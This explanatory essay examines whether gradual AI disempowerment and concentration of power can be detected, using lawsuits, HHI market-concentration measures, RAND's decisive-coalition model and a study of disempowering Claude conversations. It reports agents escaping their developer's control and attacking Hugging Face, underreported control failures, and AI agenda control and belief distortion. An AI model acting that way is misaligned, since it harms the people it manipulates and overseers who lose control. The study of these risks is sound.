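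California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November was clearly a response to the Hugging Face hack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. A company spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

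If the state's figures are right, one spectacular failure led investigators to more than 50 others that the public hadn't heard about. This helps the case for pushback, since a sudden incident can expose a slow trend. But it also means that most people hadn't noticed the trend until something dramatic happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that a June breach of an Australian government health portal also came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, and gives it as an example of the risks of underreporting.

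The response also took time. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, which is quick for a state government, but the suit only begins a process that may lead to a court order.

Other pushback had no single trigger. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the hack. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. By November, Boone reports, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to users. These cases show that governments can respond to harm that builds up one person at a time. But they involved identifiable victims, such as children whose parents can testify in court. If a population slowly loses its influence while its living standards rise, there may be nobody with an injury to sue over.

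Some employees have objected to concentrated power more directly. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was visible, but it was about who should be able to use AI and for what, and the staff objected before any disaster had occurred.

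Part of the argument in Congress has been over who may regulate AI. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers proposed a way to shut AI systems down, as Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* describes. A kill switch is a remedy for sudden failures. It would not help a ministry whose staff had slowly lost the ability to work without AI, and officials there would be afraid to use it.

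At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still setting out what a federal law should contain. *AI #197* describes his five-part plan (Mowshowitz, 2026). So some proposals to check AI companies come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in rules they can easily follow.

### Is power staying dispersed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on many people having capable AI. The best sign that they do is that closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, are only slightly ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the most advanced capabilities are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. They add that adversaries, especially governments, can match the leading models within months.

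If they are right, no company has a lasting monopoly on capable AI. But the top companies may be further ahead than outsiders can tell, because they have models they haven't released. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades.

The same lead in months can also mean very different gaps in capability. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. An intelligence explosion could therefore give the leader a decisive advantage even if its lead in months stayed the same.

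Having a model is also different from having the computing power to use it at scale. An open-weight model is a file of numbers, and a computer must calculate with many of them to produce each word, so the amount of work the model can do in a day depends on the number of chips running it. Suppose a small newspaper and an interior ministry download the same file, but the newspaper can afford to run twenty copies and the ministry can run two million. Both would get equally good answers if they asked the model to explain a new law, but only the ministry could have it read every message in the country.

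Open weights therefore help people notice a problem more than they help them compete. Twenty copies might be enough to check whether a company's AI adviser is quietly biased in the company's favour. In Hadshar's Apex story, only another advanced AI system could have checked this. Twenty copies would not be enough to replace the adviser across a whole government. Most organisations that need more would have to rent computing power from a cloud company, and three American companies hold most of it.

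Open models may not stay so close, either. Willison reports that in July Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open models. Amodei said the company had never advocated banning them, but he called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. If some open-weight developers keep up partly through distillation, a successful crackdown would widen the gap.

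### Resistance that depends on being needed

People who fear slow loss of control can accept nearly all of this and still argue that resistance may come too late. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that survived. Societies have often corrected course in time, but that doesn't guarantee they will do so against systems cleverer than they are. He mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies depended on them.

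The checks that worked best in 2026 also depended on people whose work was still needed. Employees can put pressure on an AI company because they are hard to replace, just as the screenwriters' strike had force because studios needed scripts. If AI writes most of the code and then takes over much of the research, a letter from a thousand employees will worry the company less. Lawsuits depend less on workers, but a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might hesitate to sue them.

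People also defend what they depend on. Jedlička's AI-loyalists would include everyone whose salary or services came from AI companies, so their numbers would grow as those companies ran more of the economy. Narayanan describes a smaller version of the problem, a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. Someone who can no longer do a job without AI would struggle to go on strike against it.

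This favours acting early, while people still have leverage. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks slowing AI development will require cooperation between companies and eventually governments. If nobody prepares for that in advance, he writes, "it will be too late".

Companies can also act voluntarily. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's plan for legislation came with a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. But one company's restraint does little if its rivals carry on, so pushback that could gain much more time would have to bind all of them, and probably more than one country.

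## Can market measures show concentration in time?

People can resist a concentration of power only after they recognise it, so an early indicator would shorten the detection lag. Markets are the most promising place to look for one because companies report their sales, governments collect the figures, and economists have had a standard index of concentration since 1945. If power can concentrate unnoticed even in markets, it can probably do so more easily where nobody collects such data.

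### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The shares s are percentages. If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with half the sales accounts for about two-thirds of the score. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero.

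Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the "effective number" of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Here it is about 2.6, so the market is slightly more concentrated than one with three equal firms.

American regulators use the index mainly to review mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption with evidence. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the 30% and 20% firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points, to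 5,000.

The agencies have changed their thresholds twice. From 1982 they used a level of 1,800 and a rise of 100, which they increased to 2,500 and 200 in 2010. The 2023 guidelines reversed that change, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. A merger that took a market from 1,900 to 2,050 would have triggered no presumption between 2010 and 2023, but would trigger one now. Studies of past mergers are not precise enough to show which level is right. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 figures. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told his staff in February 2025 to prize stability, and The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) reports that the guidelines were still in use in July 2026.

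Regulators can learn of a concentration before it happens only when it results from a merger, because companies must report large deals in advance. How much regulators learn depends on what the notification form requires. A more demanding form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court threw it out a year later, and companies have gone back to the 1978 form.

A series of small acquisitions can also stay below the threshold. Suppose a firm has 30% of a market, its competitors have 1% each, and it starts buying them one at a time. The first purchase adds 60 points to the HHI and the twenty-first adds exactly 100, so none of them triggers the presumption. By then the firm has 51% of the market, and the HHI has risen from 970 to 2,650. Regulators can still challenge such purchases, but they have to build their case without the presumption. If the firm reaches 51% by winning customers instead,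 regulators have no merger to review.

### Where does a market end?

Market shares depend on how the market is defined. In a country of ten equal-sized towns, each with a single independent grocer, each town's HHI is 10,000 and the national HHI is 1,000. If a supermarket chain then opens in every town and takes half of the trade, each town's HHI falls to 5,000, but the national HHI rises to 2,750.

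Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026), cites Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, who found that national concentration in product markets rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. In the ten-town example, shoppers have more choice than before, so the local figure is the better guide to prices. The national figure may be the better guide to power, because a single company now makes half the country's grocery sales and can spend the proceeds on lobbying.

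Concentration among the developers of AI models also depends on how one counts. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) treats scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderate concentration. Counting the leading models that each organisation released in 2025 gives an HHI of about 490, which is unconcentrated. Use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, gave a score of 1,149 on 20 July 2026, which is moderately concentrated. Counting all the developers in a country as one gives a highly concentrated score of about 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, although the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models.

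None of these scores is wrong, but they measure different things. The country score is useful for assessing rivalry between the United States and China, but of little use for judging whether one company could dominate its own government. The OpenRouter score probably understates concentration among ordinary users, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the score leaves out people who use the same company's chatbot every day.

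A low score today may not last, either. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, inherently tends to concentrate because of economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If it costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 100 million has to recover only $10. The same chips, data and engineers can also support several products. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak describes how this advantage could grow as better models bring in customers whose payments finance more computing power.

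The scores for individual companies don't yet show such a trend, but market shares only measure concentration that has already happened. The cost of training and serving models can help predict whether it will increase. If Korinek and Vipra are right, regulators who wait for the HHI to reach 1,800 will be relying on a late signal.

### Competitors with the same owners

The HHI treats every firm as an independent competitor. But large investment funds often hold shares in several firms in the same industry, which economists call common ownership. An investor who owns equal stakes in two airlines gains nothing when one takes a passenger from the other.

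VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes the modified HHI (MHHI) as a version of the index that takes overlapping ownership into account. For two firms whose investors overlap to the same degree on both sides, the formula is

MHHI = s₁² + s₂² + 2w·s₁s₂

The weight w measures how much the investors who control one firm gain from the other firm's profits, relative to their gain from the first firm's. If the firms have no investors in common, w is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary HHI. If the same investors own both firms in the same proportions, w is 1. Two firms with half the market each have an HHI of 5,000. With w at 1, their modified index is 2,500 + 2,500 + 2 × 50 × 50 = 10,000, the same as a monopoly's. With w at one half, the index is 7,500.

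The formula shows what the owners would want managers to do, but managers may not do it. An airline's executives will compete less only if the shared investors' interests influence their decisions, for example through how their pay is set.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested the idea on American airlines. They found that common ownership added ten times as much concentration as regulators presumed likely to increase market power. The regulators' threshold was then 200 points, which suggests that common ownership added about 2,000. Fares tended to rise on routes where common ownership rose. In a 2017 draft, Azar and colleagues reported the same pattern when they used only the ownership changes that followed the combination of two large investors. Two investment firms are unlikely to merge because of ticket prices on a particular route, so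 this result helps to rule out the possibility that fares were affecting ownership. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, called the study potentially the first empirical evidence that this very common pattern of ownership was reducing competition.

The main criticism is that the modified index also contains market shares. If an airline pulls out of a route, its competitors gain passengers and can charge more. The index changes at the same time, although no investor has bought or sold anything. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, concluded that the link with fares came entirely from the market shares and not from ownership or control. Their argument relied on a test meant to hold market shares fixed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership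 Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the test did not hold them fixed. They wrote that because airlines enter and leave the routes in the data, the supposedly fixed measure moved strongly in the opposite direction to market shares.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry but fell with common ownership across industries. An investor who owns hotels and consulting firms as well as airlines may prefer cheap flights, because those other businesses depend on travel. Holdings by the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were associated with lower fares, though this result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Holdings by other shareholders were associated with higher fares.

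The overlap in ownership is therefore well established, but its effect on fares remains uncertain. About eight years after the first draft, the two sides were still arguing over whether a single test had held market shares fixed. Even low fares would not show that power remains dispersed. If three fund managers cast many of the votes at competing airlines, fewer organizations have to agree on a decision that affects the whole industry, even if passengers pay less than before.

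### The dispute over American markups

A larger dispute is about whether American firms as a whole have gained market power since about 1980. Much of it centers on markups, the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. A shop that pays $100 for a bicycle and sells it for $121 has a markup of roughly 21%.

Akimitsu summarises the main studies. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup had risen from 21% in 1980 to 61%, with most of the increase among the firms with the highest markups. Grullon, Larkin and Michaely found in 2019 that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated after the late 1990s, and that profit margins had risen without a matching gain in efficiency. David Autor and his colleagues found that concentration had risen in most sectors since the early 1980s, and linked this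 to the fall in workers' share of income as business moved to a few "superstar" firms.

Critics question both the measurements and what they mean. Chad Syverson pointed out in 2019 that estimates of markups from company accounts rest on strong assumptions. Accounts record what a firm spent in total, and researchers must infer from that total what one more unit would have cost. Carl Shapiro argued that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, which is competition working as it should. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against inferring market power from concentration and called for studies of one industry at a time.

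The disagreement was still open in 2026, when C. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang published a study of narrowly defined product markets, similar to those regulators use. They found that the median HHI had fallen between 1994 and 2019. This contradicts the claim that most American markets have steadily become more concentrated. It does not refute the markup estimates, because a firm can raise its markup without gaining market share, for example if its costs fall and it keeps its prices the same.

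More than forty years after the supposed rise began, economists still disagree about whether it happened, and partly about what would count as a rise. Either detection has lagged by decades, or many researchers have raised a false alarm, which will make the next alarm less convincing. The arithmetic causes little of the delay, because anyone with the market shares can calculate an HHI in minutes. Economists argue about where to draw the market's boundaries, how to estimate costs, and whether a high score is bad.

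### The AI supply chain on one index

Several AI companies can compete for customers while relying on the same supplier. Suppose five equally large model developers all rent their computers from one cloud company. The HHI is 2,000 for models and 10,000 for the cloud. The cloud company could shut down any of the five developers. Marciniak notes that, among real products, several models may depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier.

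Akimitsu measured concentration in each layer of the industry with the HHI, using figures available in July 2026. The layers run from the models people use, through cloud services and chips, to refined minerals. Where a source grouped small suppliers together as "others", Akimitsu left out their squared shares, so those scores are minimums. The quality of the data varies. Gallium has official production statistics, but the cloud score uses companies' revenue as a substitute for their computing capacity.

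| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest provider) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
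| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and packaging joins the two into a working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the most advanced circuits. For AI chips, Akimitsu has only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which alone would contribute 7,396 points. Competition authorities have mostly studied models, which are among the least concentrated layers. The most concentrated layers largely fall outside American merger law because they belong to foreign companies or depend on foreign states.

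Gallium, a metal used in some chips, shows how such a position can build up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium became available, and each decision made business sense. The HHI for gallium production was already 9,401 in 2020. China began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

A measure of prices would have missed the danger. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price doubles, the chip costs only 0.1% more, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China's power came from its ability to refuse to sell. Production statistics, unlike prices, revealed that ability years before China used it. In this case the detection lag was short, at least for anyone who read mineral statistics, but the response was still late. Companies in Australia, Canada, Greece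 and elsewhere announced a wave of projects to recover gallium only after the export controls.

### Contracts and business relationships

A contract can shift control without changing anyone's market share. If a cloud company buys the exclusive right to distribute a developer's models, or a chip buyer secures first claim on next year's output, competitors lose options without any change in sales figures. The HHI also leaves out investments between competitors. For example, Amazon develops its own models and has agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, but the index treats the two companies as fully independent.

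Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to make such links visible. They began with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for reports of their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026, which produced over 13,000 documents. A language model read each document twice and recorded who had supplied, financed, bought or partnered with whom. Removing duplicates and organisations that rarely appeared left a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status.

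They then calculated an HHI in which a company's share is its share of all the recorded relationships. On the 10,000-point scale, the network of 3,677 companies scores only about 200, the same as a market of 51 companies with equal shares. Computing and hardware score about 540, and models about 360. These scores are very low by the standards of merger law. But the top 10% of companies hold about 80% of the relationships, and Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most.

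The low scores are misleading because every relationship counts the same, regardless of its value. Suppose one large chipmaker has ten contracts worth $10 billion each, and ten small chipmakers each have ten contracts worth $10 million. The eleven firms have equal shares if measured by number of contracts, which gives an HHI of 909. If measured by value, the large firm has 99% of the market and the HHI is about 9,800. Cen and colleagues accept that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

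Counting relationships also overlooks suppliers that have few customers but cannot be replaced. The whole industry depends on ASML through its contracts with only a handful of chipmakers. When Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far upstream they are, meaning how much they supply to others rather than buy from them, TSMC came first. Google, which has the most relationships overall, was not in the top six.

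Press coverage may push the figures in the other direction, since journalists report on famous companies more often than obscure ones. Private deals don't appear at all. Even the size of a well-publicised deal can be unclear. In February 2026, some news reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion, while others put it at roughly $20 billion.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The top companies' share of relationships has grown since 2023, but so has the effective number of companies, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen if many small companies join. Suppose a market starts with ten equal firms, so its HHI is 1,000 and the top 10% (one firm) has 10% of the business. Ninety small firms then enter and take 20% between them. The HHI falls to about 644, while the top 10% (the original ten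 firms) now has 80%. Whether this market has become more concentrated depends on whether the ninety newcomers could ever challenge the original ten.

### How much warning the measures give

Some of these measures are quick. OpenRouter's figures change from day to day, and companies report large mergers before completing them. Others are far too slow for AI. The study by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang appeared seven years after its data ended, while the whole of Hadshar's Apex story spans six years.

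Regulators can still act on a simple number before economists agree on what it means, because the law presumes that large mergers in concentrated markets are harmful and makes the companies prove otherwise. This saves time but will sometimes block a harmless deal. That trade is often sensible when a process may become irreversible. But the presumption applies only to mergers, and most of the changes that worry Kulveit's group and Hadshar don't require a merger. For example, a developer can grow by selling a better model, and a ministry can come to depend on it through a series of contracts.

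Even a prompt and accurate measure would show only how much each firm sells. A firm with 90% of the market for zips has little influence over anyone. Market share also gives a company little leverage if new competitors can easily enter or if its customers are powerful. ASML has the highest possible score on such a measure, yet the Dutch government has prevented it from selling its most advanced machines to China.

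Marciniak suggests that market power starts to resemble government when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to appeal. Market share is mainly evidence of how hard the provider is to replace. Profits can also buy political influence, but a very profitable company may still fail to get what it wants from parliament.

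The effective number of firms also doesn't show how many people have to agree to a decision. If ten equal AI companies all need the same minister's permission to operate, the effective number is ten, but one person can stop any of them. Market share can also understate a company's power. A company with 5% of the cloud market adds only 25 points to the HHI, but if that 5% includes the army's command systems and the tax records, the government may find that company harder to defy than a competitor with ten times the sales.

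## Can loss of human influence over decisions be measured?

If a decision has known participants and a known rule, researchers can directly count how many people have to agree to it, a number that can't be worked out from market figures. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, propose a way to do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions.

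### Counting decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Suppose five people sit on a town's planning committee and decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a matter. Four can too, but they don't need the fourth, so the minimal coalitions are the groups of exactly three:

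5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. On this committee, each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, every minimal coalition has three members, and all the members are human. If the chair decided everything alone, the only minimal coalition would consist of the chair.

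AI can erode human influence over the committee in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, people lose their part in the decision. If the town automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide, so there are now three minimal coalitions of two members each.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Suppose the town keeps all five seats but gives some of them to AI systems that vote independently:

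| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. The change is uneven, with the first replacement alone removing six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the third, the AI systems have enough votes to pass any proposal on their own, and people no longer do.

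The number of coalitions can rise as people lose influence. If the town adds two AI members and keeps all five people, a majority is four out of seven and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Only five of the 35 consist entirely of people, even though the higher total looks like a wider spread of power.

AI systems may not vote independently, either. If they are copies of one model and always agree, they act as a single participant with several votes. Two copies can win with the support of any one person, while the three people can win without the copies only if they all agree. With a third copy, the model has a majority by itself and decides every vote, so the only minimal coalition contains no people.

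Moon and Boudreaux call a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices the end state of agency erosion. But a group that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition. The five siblings who inherited a house were in this position before anyone sold a share, because their only minimal coalition contained all five of them and each had a veto. So the end state is alarming only if the one remaining coalition is small or consists of machines.

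The third way is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. Suppose the committee has three proposals for one empty plot: a park, a library and a car park. Two members rank the park first, the library second and the car park third. Two others rank the library first, the car park second and the park third. The fifth ranks the car park first, the park second and the library third. In head-to-head votes, the park beats the library three to two, the library beats the car park four to one, and the car park beats the park three to two.

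If the committee votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. The car park wins if the first vote is between the park and the library, the park wins if it is between the library and the car park, and the library wins if it is between the car park and the park. An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore choose the result without having a vote, even though the committee still has ten minimal coalitions made up entirely of people.

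An AI system could also leave a proposal off the list. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls such agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about options they never saw. An auditor could detect it by treating the choice of agenda as a separate decision and asking who is decisive over it.

### What the model leaves open

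Counting coalitions requires a list of participants, a set of options and a decision rule. A parliament or a hospital board has all three, but a labour market or a culture has no such rule. Much of the slow loss of influence that Kulveit's group describes happens in markets and cultures, through millions of separate choices.

Simple counts also treat every decision alike. A ministry could leave people in charge of 990 decisions about parking permits and hand ten decisions about policing to AI, and people would still control 99% of its decisions.

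A coalition can formally consist of humans even if its members approve whatever software recommends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates this formal authority from effective influence, which it represents on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It also distinguishes how much influence people have now from whether they could ever regain what they have lost. For example, two hospitals might both let software make nearly every diagnosis, but if the doctors at one still work without it every Friday, that hospital could return to human diagnosis much more easily.

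Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human influence might be permanent: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Lost skills and high costs could become serious long before one coalition decides everything. The point of no return may therefore come well before that formal end state, and a society that measured its distance from the end state would overestimate how much time it had left.

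The model implies a need to track who belongs to decisive coalitions, in many areas and over many years, because no single change looks catastrophic. Moon and Boudreaux also want governments to consider minimum levels of human participation in military, democratic and infrastructure decisions. They suggest that developers, who already evaluate AI systems for capabilities and safety, also evaluate how the systems affect human decision-making. In June 2026, the RAND researchers were still developing these "agency audits".

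### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The best data so far are about individuals, not institutions. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that some people willingly hand over decisions. They wanted to measure what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

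For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment, even though those aren't her real priorities. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself under this definition, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count.

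The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. This is a fairly loose test for such a short scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreement even where a person chose "severe".

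The researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards, so they mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. Anthropic, where two of the study's authors worked when it came out, published these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
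| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Failing to correct a wrong statistic, for example, is a mild problem, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is a severe one. The most common moderate problem was handing over a few significant decisions. Handing over decisions across most of life was the rarest severe problem. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

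Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 that a user had taken a distorted action. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. Even at low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

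The study found that, among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with disempowering potential rose over time, most sharply around June 2025. Users had begun to discuss more personal subjects, but that doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest subjects.

A change in which conversations people rate might explain more of the increase. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If better models cut those complaints to 100, the same 20 conversations rise from 2% of the sample to 3.3%, although no more people are affected.

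Users generally rated conversations with disempowering potential highly, but ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often with regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, still rated their conversations favourably. Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, because people who hold them don't realise they are false.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Training with such a model might therefore leave the problem roughly unchanged.

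### From individual harm to a shift of power

Sharma and colleagues deliberately define situational disempowerment within a person's circumstances, so it can't measure how much influence those circumstances allow. A billionaire who believes a chatbot's false theory about his neighbours is disempowered in this sense, although he has as much power over his employees as before. The definition doesn't count a prisoner as disempowered if she understands her situation and acts on her values, even though she can't leave her cell. A whole population could therefore score well on all three parts of the definition while its elections stopped affecting how it was governed.

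The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose AI distorts the political beliefs of one voter in a thousand in an election with ten million voters, and each of those 10,000 people votes differently as a result. If the errors push people towards either of two candidates at random, they mostly cancel out, and one candidate gains a net advantage of around a hundred votes. If they all push people towards the same candidate, the advantage is 10,000 votes, even though the rate of individual harm is the same. To detect a shift of power, researchers would have to know whether the distortions lean in one direction and whether they affect decisions that bind other people.

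Sharma and colleagues suggest one way harm to individuals could spread to society. Before AI replaces workers entirely, people who use AI will probably compete against people who don't. If those using AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy's output will increasingly have the same flaw. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

Harm can also build up through choices that benefit the people who make them. In an economic model from MIT, AI gives people good personal answers, so they put less effort into learning. Their learning would have added to a shared stock of knowledge, and if AI is accurate enough, the loss to that stock outweighs the personal benefits. The model can have a tipping point because the stock needs constant human effort to maintain. No single conversation would look harmful, so a search for distorted beliefs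 would probably miss the whole process.

*I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks when dependence at work amounts to a loss of influence in society. It calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep over them. These indicators would come closer to measuring power than chat ratings or the number of AI users.

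### Adoption is not disempowerment

Many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that such figures don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. Suppose two programmers each have AI write 90% of their code. One reads the code, rejects what she dislikes and could write it herself. The other can't follow the code and releases whatever works. Their AI use is the same by this measure, but only the second programmer has lost much control.

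This objection applies to several figures that people might take as warnings, including AI's share of a company's code and AI's share of GDP, which Kulveit's group wants governments to track. These figures are useful for deciding where to look, because AI can hardly take over decisions in an office that doesn't use it. But by themselves they aren't enough to establish that people have lost influence.

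The post suggests also interviewing people who use AI and asking whether they feel disempowered. Interviews could easily show the difference between the two programmers, but they would work less well for people who hold false beliefs and like the conversations that produced them.

Another suggestion is to use formal definitions of power from AI research, which roughly measure how well someone could achieve many different possible goals. The post warns against making such a definition a target for AI systems. It also matters whether people can predict what a system will do. A person with a remote control for the universe could take an enormous range of actions, but would have little power if nobody had explained the buttons. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result. A reader of the post compares this with a piano, which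 lets a composer make music that the human voice alone could not.

The most practical proposal is to test overseers with planted errors that they should catch. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how broad the AI system's authority is. But override rates alone can mislead. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A careful official overrides those 20, while a careless one overrides 20 at random and usually catches none of the errors. Both officials override 2% of the recommendations, but a test with planted errors would quickly reveal which one was paying attention.

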